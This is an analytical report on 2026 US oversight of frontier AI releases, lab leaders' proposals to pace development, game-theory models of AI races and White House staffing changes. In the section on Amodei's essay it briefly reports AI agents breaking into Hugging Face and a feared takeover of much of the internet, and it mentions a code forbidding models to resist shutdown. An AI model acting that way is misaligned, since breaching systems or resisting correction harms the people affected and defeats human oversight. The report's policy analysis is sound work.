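OpenAI was preparing a new model, GPT-5.6, and had been showing it to officials for about a month. On 24 June Sam Altman discussed it with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it. The offices run by Cairncross and Kratsios asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small set of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that Altman told employees the government was approving access "customer by customer".

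OpenAI agreed, but objected in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those defending computer systems. CAISI continued testing, with OpenAI engineers in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July the company announced that everyone would get the model two days later.

| | Anthropic's Fable 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
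|---|---|---|
| When officials intervened | Three days after public release | Before release |
| Form | Licence requirement signed by Lutnick | Request from two White House offices |
| Consequence of refusing | Criminal and civil penalties | None announced |
| Customers in the meantime | None | About 20 companies at first |
| Wide access | 1 July, after 18 days of controls | 9 July, 13 days after the limited launch |

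A source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light", but a White House official said in a statement quoted in *Scoop* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the timing and scope of a release were entirely up to the companies. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* summarised the position as neither approving nor disapproving the release.

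The denial is legally correct, since the June order created no licence and OpenAI had complied with a request. But officials had vetted the first customers and Lutnick had asked about approval, so it is a much less convincing account of what happened. The denial was also useful to the White House, because if the government never gives permission, nobody can blame it for approving a model that later causes harm, and a company has no refusal to challenge in court.

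### Whether the decision became a rule

The day after the takedown, an official told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration. Less than two weeks later, a source explained the request to OpenAI by its model's "Mythos-like" ability and added, "This is what's happening with models of that caliber." That request came from White House offices, not Commerce, and went to a company whose chief executive had just sat beside Trump at the G7 summit. The request counts against the theory that the letter to Anthropic only continued its quarrel with the Pentagon. By mid-July officials were also deciding which organisations could join both companies' programmes for vetted security users, according to CNBC's sources in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). The White House called participation voluntary.

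The letter could influence OpenAI without anyone sending a second one. In the first section's invented example, a chief executive who fears restriction delays a release once the chance of restriction passes two thirds. Before 12 June, Altman had little reason to put the chance that high, because the government had never taken down a frontier model. Afterwards, a polite request was enough to influence OpenAI. Kessler made the connection in July, when he told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they ignored the voluntary process.

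Some of this would have happened without Lutnick's letter. OpenAI was already working with officials before Anthropic's models went down, and it had expected it might have to stagger the release. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the company had not expected the government to approve each customer. So the Anthropic case probably made the review stricter but did not create it.

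The June decision worked much like a rule for the labs, but it limited officials far less. On 18 June four members of Congress (2026), two from each party, asked Lutnick which criteria he had applied, whether other models had passed the same test, and who would decide when access could return. A month later Kessler could point only to the voluntary June order as the current framework. In a September interview for Axios' *Lutnick* (2026), Lutnick said Anthropic had recovered its standing because "they've done what we asked". Another company could not learn from that answer what it would have to do, and a successor to Lutnick could ask for something else. The OpenAI case does not show whether a successor would, because Lutnick, Cairncross and Kratsios were involved in both episodes.

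## Lab heads' attempts to agree on slower or safer development, 2026

While officials made separate decisions about Fable and GPT-5.6, the heads of the leading labs proposed rules for the whole industry. By mid-September, four of them had said publicly that AI was advancing too fast. By early December, most of the labs had promised audits, but they had not announced a limit on how fast any of them would develop AI.

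### Three proposals and a staff statement

In the five weeks to mid-July, Amodei, Altman and Hassabis each published a plan for regulating the most powerful models. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* found the three plans remarkably similar. All three called for outsiders to test models before public release and for the United States to set the terms. They differed mainly on who should make the final decision, and each proposed oversight similar to that of an existing regulator.

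| Author | Existing body it resembles | Who would run it | What it could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft | A federal agency | Block a model's release from the first day |
| Hassabis | FINRA, the private body that polices American stockbrokers | A standards body that the industry funds and the government oversees | Review models voluntarily at first; perhaps control access to the market later |
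| Altman | International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites | A US-led international forum | Certify countries and companies, using access to models and markets as leverage |

Amodei's agency could stop a launch against the lab's wishes, but Congress would have to create it. Hassabis's body could start sooner because its first reviews would be voluntary. Binding nobody at first also made the scheme easier to endorse, which may explain why Altman, Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella all praised it and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called it "excellent". Critics feared regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves. The largest labs already have the lawyers and security teams needed for certification, while a start-up might not.

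All three plans focused on testing models before release. A lab could comply with such a rule and still use a powerful model in-house to build a better one. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July statement by lab employees, addressed that danger, warning that companies might be close to automating AI research. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

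*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) had 1,171 signatories in July. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) put the number above 1,300 in late September. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. They called for the means to slow down because each company is under intense pressure not to do so alone. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, signed to help establish "common knowledge" that the labs might need to coordinate. In game theory, a fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

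In August the labs seemed to be moving more cautiously. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared them to racing drivers lined up behind a safety car, but noted that they had no formal agreement to slow down.

### Amodei's September essay

Early in September Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common, according to Sloan's *Pacing consensus* (2026). Days later Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and said the labs were "gambling with our lives", as Rosenbacke and colleagues recount.

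In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet.

He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behavior. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argued that with current models, even an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

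The essay proposed three steps. First, each lab would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so they could check how it trains models and whether it keeps its promises. Second, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which exposes the company to scrutiny but does not require it to slow down.

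The four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on Saturday 12 September, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), but only two of their leaders accepted an obligation. Altman committed OpenAI to outside evaluators too. Musk and Hassabis expressed approval. Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Hassabis said that the direction was right but the details still needed work.

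The labs had also been talking beforehand. *AI Giants Saying AI Is Moving Too Fast* (International Business Times, 2026) reported private discussions about a new safety body. In *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, Kitson (2026) reported that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said his company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks. The essay therefore probably changed fewer minds that Saturday than the timing suggests.

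In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that the race was dangerous but objected to letting the industry police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that kept every lab in its current position would benefit the one in front. That is a good reason for someone other than Amodei to design the limits, but it does not show that he is wrong about the danger.

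Agreeing on the details proved difficult. In October Altman described to OpenAI's employees three proposals that the industry had discussed. Any pact would have to settle the question in the headline of The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*, "How Smart Is Too Smart?" Labs that all want to slow down before models become too dangerous can still disagree about when that is.

### The White House accord

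On 29 September Trump and the leaders of several AI companies signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) counts six companies, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia as taking part. The accord calls for what it describes as four layers of safety controls, which cover internal controls, internal and external audits, and board oversight.

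The signatories called the accord "morally binding" and left open the possibility of legislation, according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). But the accord has no legal force, penalties or timeline. It also does little to slow development, because a lab can follow its own safety rules, and have an auditor confirm it, while working as fast as it likes.

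*'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) summarises reports by Semafor and Politico that Zuckerberg came up with the idea for the accord and circulated the draft. The idea grew out of a conversation with Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, whom he had sat next to the week before at a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, who helped win over the other guests before a White House lunch. Two of Politico's sources said that Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text. Meta declined to comment to Politico, but Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord was "a start".

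If these reports are right, Zuckerberg's act probably passes Greenstein's first test, because without a draft the guests would have had nothing to sign that day. It is less clear that his personal views determined the content. Every signatory had to consent, so the text could include only terms that the least willing signatory would accept, as formal models of bargaining also predict. Amodei might have written a stricter draft and collected fewer signatures.

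Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the lunch. The missing signatures are weak evidence that the companies opposed safety rules. Two weeks earlier, Microsoft had published a draft code of conduct that requires its own models never to resist correction or shutdown.

### Why people who fear a race may still race

People on internet forums about AI risk often ask why the lab heads don't simply agree to stop, since Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Musk have all warned that AI could be catastrophic. They suggest that such a small group of rich and capable people could arrange a joint pause if they wanted one, and work out how to enforce it afterwards. They suspect that talk of an unstoppable arms race is partly an excuse.

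In a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, each AI developer chooses how much care to take. Care slows a developer down, so competition pushes everyone to skimp on safety. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, credit the model with first formalising this race to the bottom. They also note the model's surprising finding that knowing too much about a rival's progress can make disaster more likely, since a developer who sees that the race is close has more reason to cut corners.

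Later models give more weight to the possibility that a disaster would be too bad for winning to be worth the risk. To see why that matters, suppose two lab heads must each choose to pace or to race. The numbers are one leader's payoffs, and the other's are the same with the roles reversed.

| | The rival paces | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| This leader paces | 4 | 0 |
| This leader races | 3 | 2 |

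This is an assurance game, like the one OpenAI's employees faced in 2023. Each leader wants to pace only if the other will. If p is the chance that the rival paces, pacing is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Pacing is better only if p is above two thirds. So two leaders who both want a slowdown and would keep to it can still race if each is only 60 percent sure the other will pace.

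More players make this harder. If a leader has three rivals and any one of them can spoil the slowdown by racing, the chance that all three pace must exceed two thirds. If they decide independently, each must be about 87 percent likely to pace, since 0.87 cubed is roughly two thirds.

Real lab heads do not decide independently, so public statements could help. When four of them endorse a slower pace within hours of each other, each has reason to think better of the others' intentions, and each knows that the others do too. But in the table, a leader gains when the rival slows down, whether or not that leader plans to do the same, so someone planning to race would call for a slowdown just as readily. Giving outside evaluators access to the lab is more convincing, because they can see what it is doing.

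If the lone racer's payoff rises from 3 to 5, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is now better whether the rival paces (5 rather than 4) or races (2 rather than 0). Both leaders would still prefer joint pacing to a joint race, so they can sincerely ask for a slowdown while they continue to race. Trust doesn't help, because a leader who was certain that the rival would pace would still race.

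Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, argues that AI development has this second structure and scores it as a worse coordination problem than climate change or nuclear weapons. The score is a rule of thumb, and the mathematics assumes that racing is the better choice whatever the others do, which is disputed.

Dasdan also allows that repeated play can sustain cooperation. Suppose each lab in the second game paces until it sees the other race, then races in every later round. A lab that cheats gets 5 once and 2 in every later round, instead of 4 each time. Cheating gains a lab nothing as long as it gives the next round at least a third as much weight as the current one. If cheating takes four rounds to discover, the weight has to be about three quarters or more. The threat of permanent racing is a weak deterrent, though, if a few rounds of secret racing could win the contest outright,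 as people fear could happen with AI that builds AI.

Fudenberg and Koh find that even firms interested only in profit may hold back. In their model, two firms choose how fast to advance while a safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, rises at a fixed, slower speed. Once the leading firm's capabilities pass the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is low, racing is the stable outcome. If it is high, the model's pacing strategy is stable and permanent racing is not. At intermediate levels of risk, both are stable, so each firm's expectations about the other matter, much as in the first table.

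In a simple case of the model, racing carries a constant yearly risk of disaster. Let k be the rate at which both firms' profits grow when they race, and let g be the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed. Both firms do better by keeping pace with safety progress than by racing forever when the yearly risk exceeds (1 − g)k. If profits grow at 20 percent a year and safety advances at half of top speed, the threshold is about 10 percent a year. That is a high risk for a firm to run, but the firms in the model count only their own lost profits.

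### How a leader's values can change the game

The difference between a payoff of 3 and one of 5 depends partly on the person in charge. Roussel and colleagues model governments, not companies, and assume that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. In a simplified version of their model, the choice to race depends on how bad the decision-maker considers a catastrophe. Suppose a safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 0, and a catastrophe −C. If two equally strong rivals both pause, each wins half the time and expects 0.5. Someone who races alone wins for sure if there is no catastrophe, and so expects 0.85 − 0.15C. This is less than the 0.5 expected when both pause if C exceeds about 2.3.

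If the risk of catastrophe is 15 percent, a leader who thinks a catastrophe would be twice as bad as winning is good is in a prisoner's dilemma. One who thinks it would be three times as bad is in an assurance game, where trust could be enough for cooperation. Beliefs about the risk matter as much. At 5 percent, a leader would have to think a catastrophe more than nine times as bad as winning is good to be in an assurance game. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent, but an executive looking at the same evidence could put it at 1 percent.

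This is the best theoretical argument for the strong claim in the report's first section. Two people could hold the same office at the same lab, with the same rivals and technology, and still be playing different games. They would pass Greenstein's second test even if both were rational and honest.

But the argument applies better to reckless leaders than to cautious ones. If one leader values racing alone at 5, that leader will race, and the others should race too, however cautious they are, because pacing against a racer gives them 0. One leader can therefore break a slowdown that everyone else wants, but no leader can bring one about alone. If Anthropic replaced Amodei with someone twice as worried, it could still be in the same race.

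Roussel and colleagues find that the temptation to race is greatest when rivals are nearly level, and that a pause becomes easier when winning brings less of an advantage. Two of them work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. The conclusion depends largely on the 15 percent figure, as the example shows, but readers can substitute another number.

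### Investors, Chinese labs and antitrust law

A leader's values can decide the outcome only if the leader controls the company. Zuckerberg does, but others could take power away from Altman, Amodei and Hassabis. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic signed agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Such contracts make sense only if the company grows very quickly. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Amodei warning in January that AI is "such a glittering prize" that civilisation would struggle to restrain it.

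Investors are a stronger obstacle to one lab slowing alone than to all labs slowing together. A lab that slows alone may lose customers to a rival. If every lab slows, each may keep its customers and spend less on its next model, so investors too might prefer the payoff of 4 to the payoff of 2 in the first table. Computing contracts remain a difficulty because labs must pay for them whether or not they slow down, though a lab could use more of its chips to serve customers and fewer to train models.

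Chinese labs have signed none of this, and TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reported that China called the proposal a "Cold War tactic". Amodei thinks the need to stay ahead of China limits how far democracies can slow down, and that ambitious global agreements are unlikely. In May, Anthropic argued that democracies had a substantial lead in computing power and should not squander it.

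Labs that slow down can gain only as much time as their lead before rivals catch up. Suppose American labs are eight months ahead and halve their speed while Chinese labs keep theirs. The Chinese labs draw level after 16 months, when the Americans have made the progress that would have taken them eight months at full speed. The Americans have therefore gained eight months, and a gentler or sharper slowdown would give the same total. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, so a pact among democracies would be enough only if their lead were that long. This assumes that Chinese labs advance on their own. If they depend partly on copying American models, they would slow down too.

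A forum for talks would help less with China than it would among the American labs. The lab heads could probably reach Xi if they tried, and Zuckerberg got his idea for the accord at a dinner in Xi's honour. But talking would not let either side check what the other was training. The United States and the Soviet Union solved a similar problem in 1987 by letting each other's inspectors into missile sites, and an AI agreement would need some equivalent.

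Antitrust law is a more immediate obstacle for the American labs. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements between competitors that restrain trade, and a promise to improve products more slowly looks much like one. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal for labs to stop together when a model fails a safety test, had already identified this problem.

Amodei wrote in his essay that some safety conversations between labs would need a narrow government waiver. Two days later Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. On 18 September four consumers filed a class action accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI of agreeing to slow down. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. The complaint says the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in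 public", and treats Amodei's remark about a waiver as evidence that they knew the risk.

The lawsuit does not allege that the safety concerns are fake, and its case does not depend on that. A cartel has much the same structure as a safety pact, since the members of either gain if they all hold back, and each may be tempted to cheat. They differ in whether the public also gains, which the labs are badly placed to judge. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". That seems too harsh on Amodei, who asked for government mediation as well as a waiver, but the suspicion is reasonable when the companies asking would also save money.

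The law therefore discourages rivals from telling each other clearly that they will hold back, which is what an assurance game calls for. Any lab can still admit evaluators or delay a model on its own. A government could also impose the same limit on every lab, since companies can obey a law without first agreeing with each other.

By early December the lab heads were calling for limits on AI development. Amodei proposed a pause of 60 to 90 days before a lab could use a new model to help develop the next one, along with compulsory risk assessments and audits. He also suggested that the government should be able to block training as well as releases. OpenAI's leaders said labs should prove their safety measures before building more capable systems. David Sacks called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for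 limits* (2026). A compulsory pause with real penalties would reduce what any American lab could gain by racing ahead while the others slowed down, even one whose leader does not share Amodei's fears. But it would also move the decision from the lab heads to Congress and the White House.

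## Changes of officials in the White House and the Commerce Department, 2026

Several officials who handled Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 soon left their posts. By the end of November 2026, the White House had a new chief of staff, a new official in charge of AI and an acting national cyber director, and the Commerce Department's testing centre had lost two directors since April.

If an office changes hands and policy changes soon afterwards, the new holder may be the reason. If policy stays the same, the old holder probably mattered less than the office, or less than the president. This is a rough test, because something else may have changed in the same month. A president may also replace an official to carry out a policy change already decided on, so that the appointment is a result of the change rather than its cause. Statistical studies of turnover can reduce these problems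 by pooling hundreds of cases, but here there are only seven.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Policy before | Policy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | David Sacks gives up his post as Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency | Light regulation; opposition to state AI laws; more chip sales abroad | Voluntary model reviews and temporary export controls on Anthropic, both in June |
| April | The testing centre's new director loses the job within days; Chris Fall takes over | Voluntary testing | Voluntary testing |
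| June | Sriram Krishnan, a senior AI adviser and ally of Sacks, prepares to leave | Reviews just ordered; Anthropic's models under export controls | Controls lifted on 30 June; review framework finished but not published |
| July | Fall resigns after three months | Voluntary testing | Voluntary testing; by August the centre has stopped publishing its reports |
| 4 October | Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, becomes "AI czar" | Voluntary reviews; companies police themselves | The same, while a task force prepares recommendations |
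| 9 November | Stephen Miller replaces Susie Wiles as chief of staff | As in October | Too recent to judge |
| 19 November | Sean Cairncross's departure as national cyber director becomes public; Clayton later fills in | As in October | Too recent to judge |

Policy changed most between March and June, a period with little turnover among senior officials. Trump, Wiles, Bessent, Lutnick and Cairncross all kept their jobs, yet an administration that had argued against regulating AI began to review new models and forced one off the market. The most likely cause is the arrival of Mythos in April. Sacks had left only weeks before, so his absence may also have contributed, and the dates alone are not enough to separate the two effects.

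Officials left and joined from July to October, but the voluntary reviews continued. This is weak evidence against the slogan that personnel is policy, because the officials who left that summer had little formal power, and those who had mattered most in May and June stayed until November.

### Where officials sit

Allison's third model of government, after the unitary actor and the organisation that follows its routines, is bureaucratic politics, in which decisions result from bargaining among officials in different posts. Each official has different duties, information and things to lose, and the result may be a compromise that none of them would have chosen. The model involves only a few players, but it explains much of what they want by the offices they hold.

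Miles's law, "where you stand depends on where you sit", sums up that part of the theory. It is named after Rufus Miles, an official in the US budget bureau in the late 1940s. One of his examiners, a stern critic of an agency's spending, took a better-paid job at that agency. Miles correctly predicted that the man would soon be defending its budget. If the law always held, few officials would pass Greenstein's second test, because anyone in the same job would take the same position.

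Officials do not always take the position their office would suggest, even in the case that Allison studied. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, argued for a blockade, while the treasury secretary, Douglas Dillon, favored an air strike.

The political scientist Stephen Krasner made a different objection in *Are Bureaucracies Important?* (1972). The president chooses the most important officials, decides which of them to listen to, and sets many of the rules under which they bargain. An apparent struggle between departments may therefore reflect what the president wants. Krasner also thought the theory gave presidents an excuse, since voters can hardly hold them responsible for what "the bureaucracy" did. He accepted that departments can make policy for themselves when the president isn't paying attention.

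Suppose policy runs from 0, meaning no federal oversight of AI, to 10, meaning compulsory licences. The president wants 3, and four advisers want 1, 2, 6 and 7. If the advisers bargain as equals and settle on the average, policy will be 4. If the president then replaces the strictest adviser with a second one who wants 1, the average falls to 2.5. If the president decides alone, policy is 3 before and after the change. But presidents don't replace advisers at random. If this one made the change because his own preference had fallen to 2.5, policy would end at 2.5 under either theory, and we couldn't tell from that outcome alone which theory is right.

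### The camps of autumn 2026

*Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) described an administration split over how much to regulate AI. Bessent and Wiles had worked behind the scenes for some oversight, including the voluntary reviews. Sacks and the Pentagon's Emil Michael were wary of anything that might slow development or shield the biggest labs from competition.

Bessent's support for the reviews fits his office, because the Treasury worries about banks and Mythos could help people break into them. But a treasury secretary also has good reason to want the AI boom to continue, so opposing the reviews would have fit his office just as well.

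Michael is another awkward case for predicting officials' opinions from their offices. Someone who buys technology for the armed forces might well dislike rules that delay it. But the National Security Agency, which reportedly pushed for emergency controls on Anthropic, belongs to the same department. An analyst has to decide how finely to divide the offices, and it is easy to choose a division that fits after learning who said what.

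Sacks has argued for light regulation both in office and out of it, so his post can't explain his position. The Revolving Door Project, a campaign group that monitors ties between officials and industry, points to his money. In *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), it says he had hundreds of conflicting investments in AI and cryptocurrency companies while he worked at the White House. The group is hostile to him, as the title suggests, and Sacks did take steps to sell some holdings. He may also believe what he says. The saying about "where you sit" refers to a person's office, and extending it to investments and a former career changes its meaning.

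Quarrels over who should be in charge are easier to explain by the posts officials hold than by the individuals in them. Cairncross and Bessent clashed over how far the Treasury should be involved in the response to new models, and two other people in those posts could easily have done the same.

*Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (Curi, 2026) reports a similar rivalry between the Commerce Department and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which Michael Kratsios runs. Commerce has the legal powers, including export controls, and one source dismissed the science office as a shop of "thinkers". At an international summit in September, Kratsios led one day's programme and Lutnick the next. Sources disagreed about whether Elon Musk spoke by video because of poor coordination. A White House spokesperson called the story "fake news", and Kratsios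 said "We're one team". The rivalry probably existed, since both offices had a claim to lead, but the anecdote about Musk adds little evidence of it.

The camps are also hard to reconcile with Krasner's objection. Trump appointed Bessent, Wiles, Sacks and Michael, so if presidents pick people who share their views, these four should have agreed more. The White House does try to pick such people. Dean Ball, the main drafter of its 2025 AI Action Plan, described the job interviews in Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*. Candidates had to predict what position the president would take on a question he had never discussed with them, and argue for their answer.

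That method works only if the president has a view to predict. A candidate could make a good guess about trade or immigration, but Trump may have had no settled opinion on a classified test for a model's hacking ability, and equally loyal officials could guess differently. This fits Krasner's exception for presidents who are not paying attention. It also fits the May cancellation, when Trump turned against an order his staff had expected him to sign.

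### Influence after leaving office

About two months after giving up his White House post, Sacks made the phone call that probably caused that cancellation. In September he was still talking to Trump about AI. He also told ministers at the summit, by video, that he opposed a new AI regulator because "a thicket of laws" already applied. The administration was then considering a body modelled on FINRA, as Hassabis had proposed.

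He still had a government role, having become co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology in March. The council writes reports and has no power over companies. It gives him something of a platform, since Trump has asked it for a report on AI's risks. But any member can write a report, which is far more common than being able to reach the president by phone the morning before a signing.

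Ball's experience makes this less surprising. He said that his own office had no formal power and that job titles below the top rank mattered little. In his view, officials gained influence by being useful in meetings or by "holding the pen" on a document, because the person drafting it has to choose between departments' conflicting comments. This view reflects well on Ball, who had no grand title in government, but it describes Sacks better than an organisation chart does.

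Access to Trump has limits too, since Sacks could not prevent the voluntary reviews. His influence depends on Trump continuing to take his calls, whereas Lutnick's successor will inherit the power to sign a licensing letter.

Krishnan's departure seems to have changed less, partly because other people shared his views. He had defended Sacks's approach inside the White House after Sacks left. By June, Axios reported, Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council was defending it. The three men held different posts, so the approach was not tied to any one office. A few-player model that gave Krishnan a large independent role would have overestimated the effect of his departure.

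### The testing centre moves closer to the White House

The centre now called CAISSI is the best evidence that who held an office did not matter much. One director left in April, within days of being hired, and Fall left in July. Collins (2026), in *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned*, noted that nobody had given a reason for Fall's departure. The head of the centre's parent institute has also served as acting director since then. Companies kept submitting models voluntarily throughout, and by October Google's top model had been reviewed, as had OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

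CAISI's directors had very little power. The centre has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. It can test a model but cannot block one. A director could have had more influence over what the public learned. In August members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its findings on AI systems. A permanent director might have resisted that change if it came after Fall resigned, but his departure cannot explain it if it came earlier.

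Control of the centre was already moving from Commerce to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that in about April Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage it. In October the White House planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to work under Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with Commerce.

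Bureaucratic politics suggests that Lutnick would guard his department's territory, so the invitation is odd. The story came from a senior Commerce official and makes the department look generous. It may be true, but Lutnick may also have been making the best of a demand he could not refuse.

By 8 November, two former officials had told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could soften findings to please the industry. Others think that the tiny centre would gain attention and money by being closer to the president. Both could happen, but the arrangement would do most harm if a test result was unfavourable and the White House preferred not to publish it. Since the centre has stopped publishing, outsiders might never learn of such a result.

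This episode supports Krasner, because the rules of the bargaining changed while the president and the commerce secretary stayed the same. In 2025, Ball recalled, the White House generally left the Commerce Department to write its own rules. A year later, the White House was taking direct charge of some of the department's staff.

### The contest for AI czar and the task force

On the weekend of 19 September, Trump announced that he would create an "AI Force" and appoint a czar to lead his AI policy. The announcement surprised his advisers. *Trump wants an "AI Force" to fight "doomers"* (Curi, 2026) listed five names to watch: Krishnan, Cairncross, Michael, the investor Chamath Palihapitiya, and Scott Kupor, the head of the government's personnel office. A day later, *Bessent eyed for Trump's 'AI czar'* (Gold and Talcott, 2026) cited three sources who said Bessent was emerging as a frontrunner.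 On 4 October Trump named Clayton, who was not one of these six.

Well-informed reporters could not predict two weeks ahead who would hold the post. That is discouraging for anyone who hopes to forecast policy from officials' characters, because they must first predict who the officials will be.

The contest also provides unusually direct evidence on Greenstein's second test. Reporters named six other candidates from both camps. Bessent wanted some oversight, whereas Michael and Krishnan were sceptical of it. If Trump seriously considered all of them, the choice of czar could have mattered. But the lists may partly reflect what candidates' friends told reporters, and Trump could have overruled whichever candidate he chose.

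Conflict-of-interest law narrowed the field of candidates, largely regardless of their views on AI. Temporary government employees may not work on matters in which they have a financial stake, so a candidate from Anthropic or OpenAI would probably have had to sell shares just before the company went public. This favored people already in government, such as Clayton, who had become director of national intelligence in August after serving as chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission and then as a federal prosecutor in New York.

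Clayton leads Trump's Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators, consumers, religious organisations and others (NPR, *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*, 2026). Kupor is co-chair. The group has 120 days, so its recommendations should reach Trump in about February 2027.

Kupor has said that fixed rules could be out of date almost immediately. He and other officials hope that outside audits and reports to company boards will restrain the labs, because executives who mislead investors can face penalties under securities law. It is reasonable to hope that this will deter lies about known risks, but it does much less about a danger that a lab reports honestly and accepts. A former head of the securities regulator should understand that limit.

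Kupor also suggested that the task force might divide AI regulation among existing agencies. Bureaucratic politics predicts something similar, since every department would keep a share. If the task force instead recommends a strong new regulator, or no regulator, Trump's preference would be a better explanation. Kupor said Trump had firmly instructed the task force not to hold up innovation and to keep America ahead.

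### Wiles, Miller and Cairncross

A gatekeeper has power when the president would accept several options and doesn't look for others. If Trump would have signed either a 30-day or a 60-day review, the person who chose which draft to show him would have decided the policy.

Wiles held that position for most of 2026. The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy* calls her "the White House’s undisputed AI wrangler" over the previous eight months and describes her directing the work of the agencies involved. Axios had said in June that she did not usually deal with AI day to day. The two accounts could both be right if her role grew, or if she spent little time on AI but settled the disputes that mattered. Eight months before November is March, when Sacks left, so she may have taken over partly because nobody else of his rank was doing the job.

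Sacks's call in May showed that a gatekeeper can still fail. But Wiles was at the White House every day, which mattered more for reviving the order afterwards than one well-timed call.

On Friday 6 November Trump announced that Stephen Miller, then a deputy chief of staff, would replace Susie Wiles the following Monday (Whisnant (2026), in *Stephen Miller takes over Trump White House as Susie Wiles shifts roles*). Of the changes in the table, this one best isolates the effect of an individual official, because the president and the office stayed the same. But Republicans lost Congress that same week, so a change in AI policy over the winter could come from Miller, from the election result, or from Trump's reaction to it.

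Cairncross left as national cyber director ten days after Miller started. Matishak (2026), in *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership*, wrote that Miller had reportedly pushed for the departure because he thought Cairncross lacked the credentials. Stanciuc (2026), in *Kirsten Davies replaces Cairncross as US national cyber director*, cited a source who said that Trump "fully supported" firing him. But two sources told Axios that Cairncross did not want to serve another two years and left on good terms so that the Senate could confirm a successor before Democrats took control in January.

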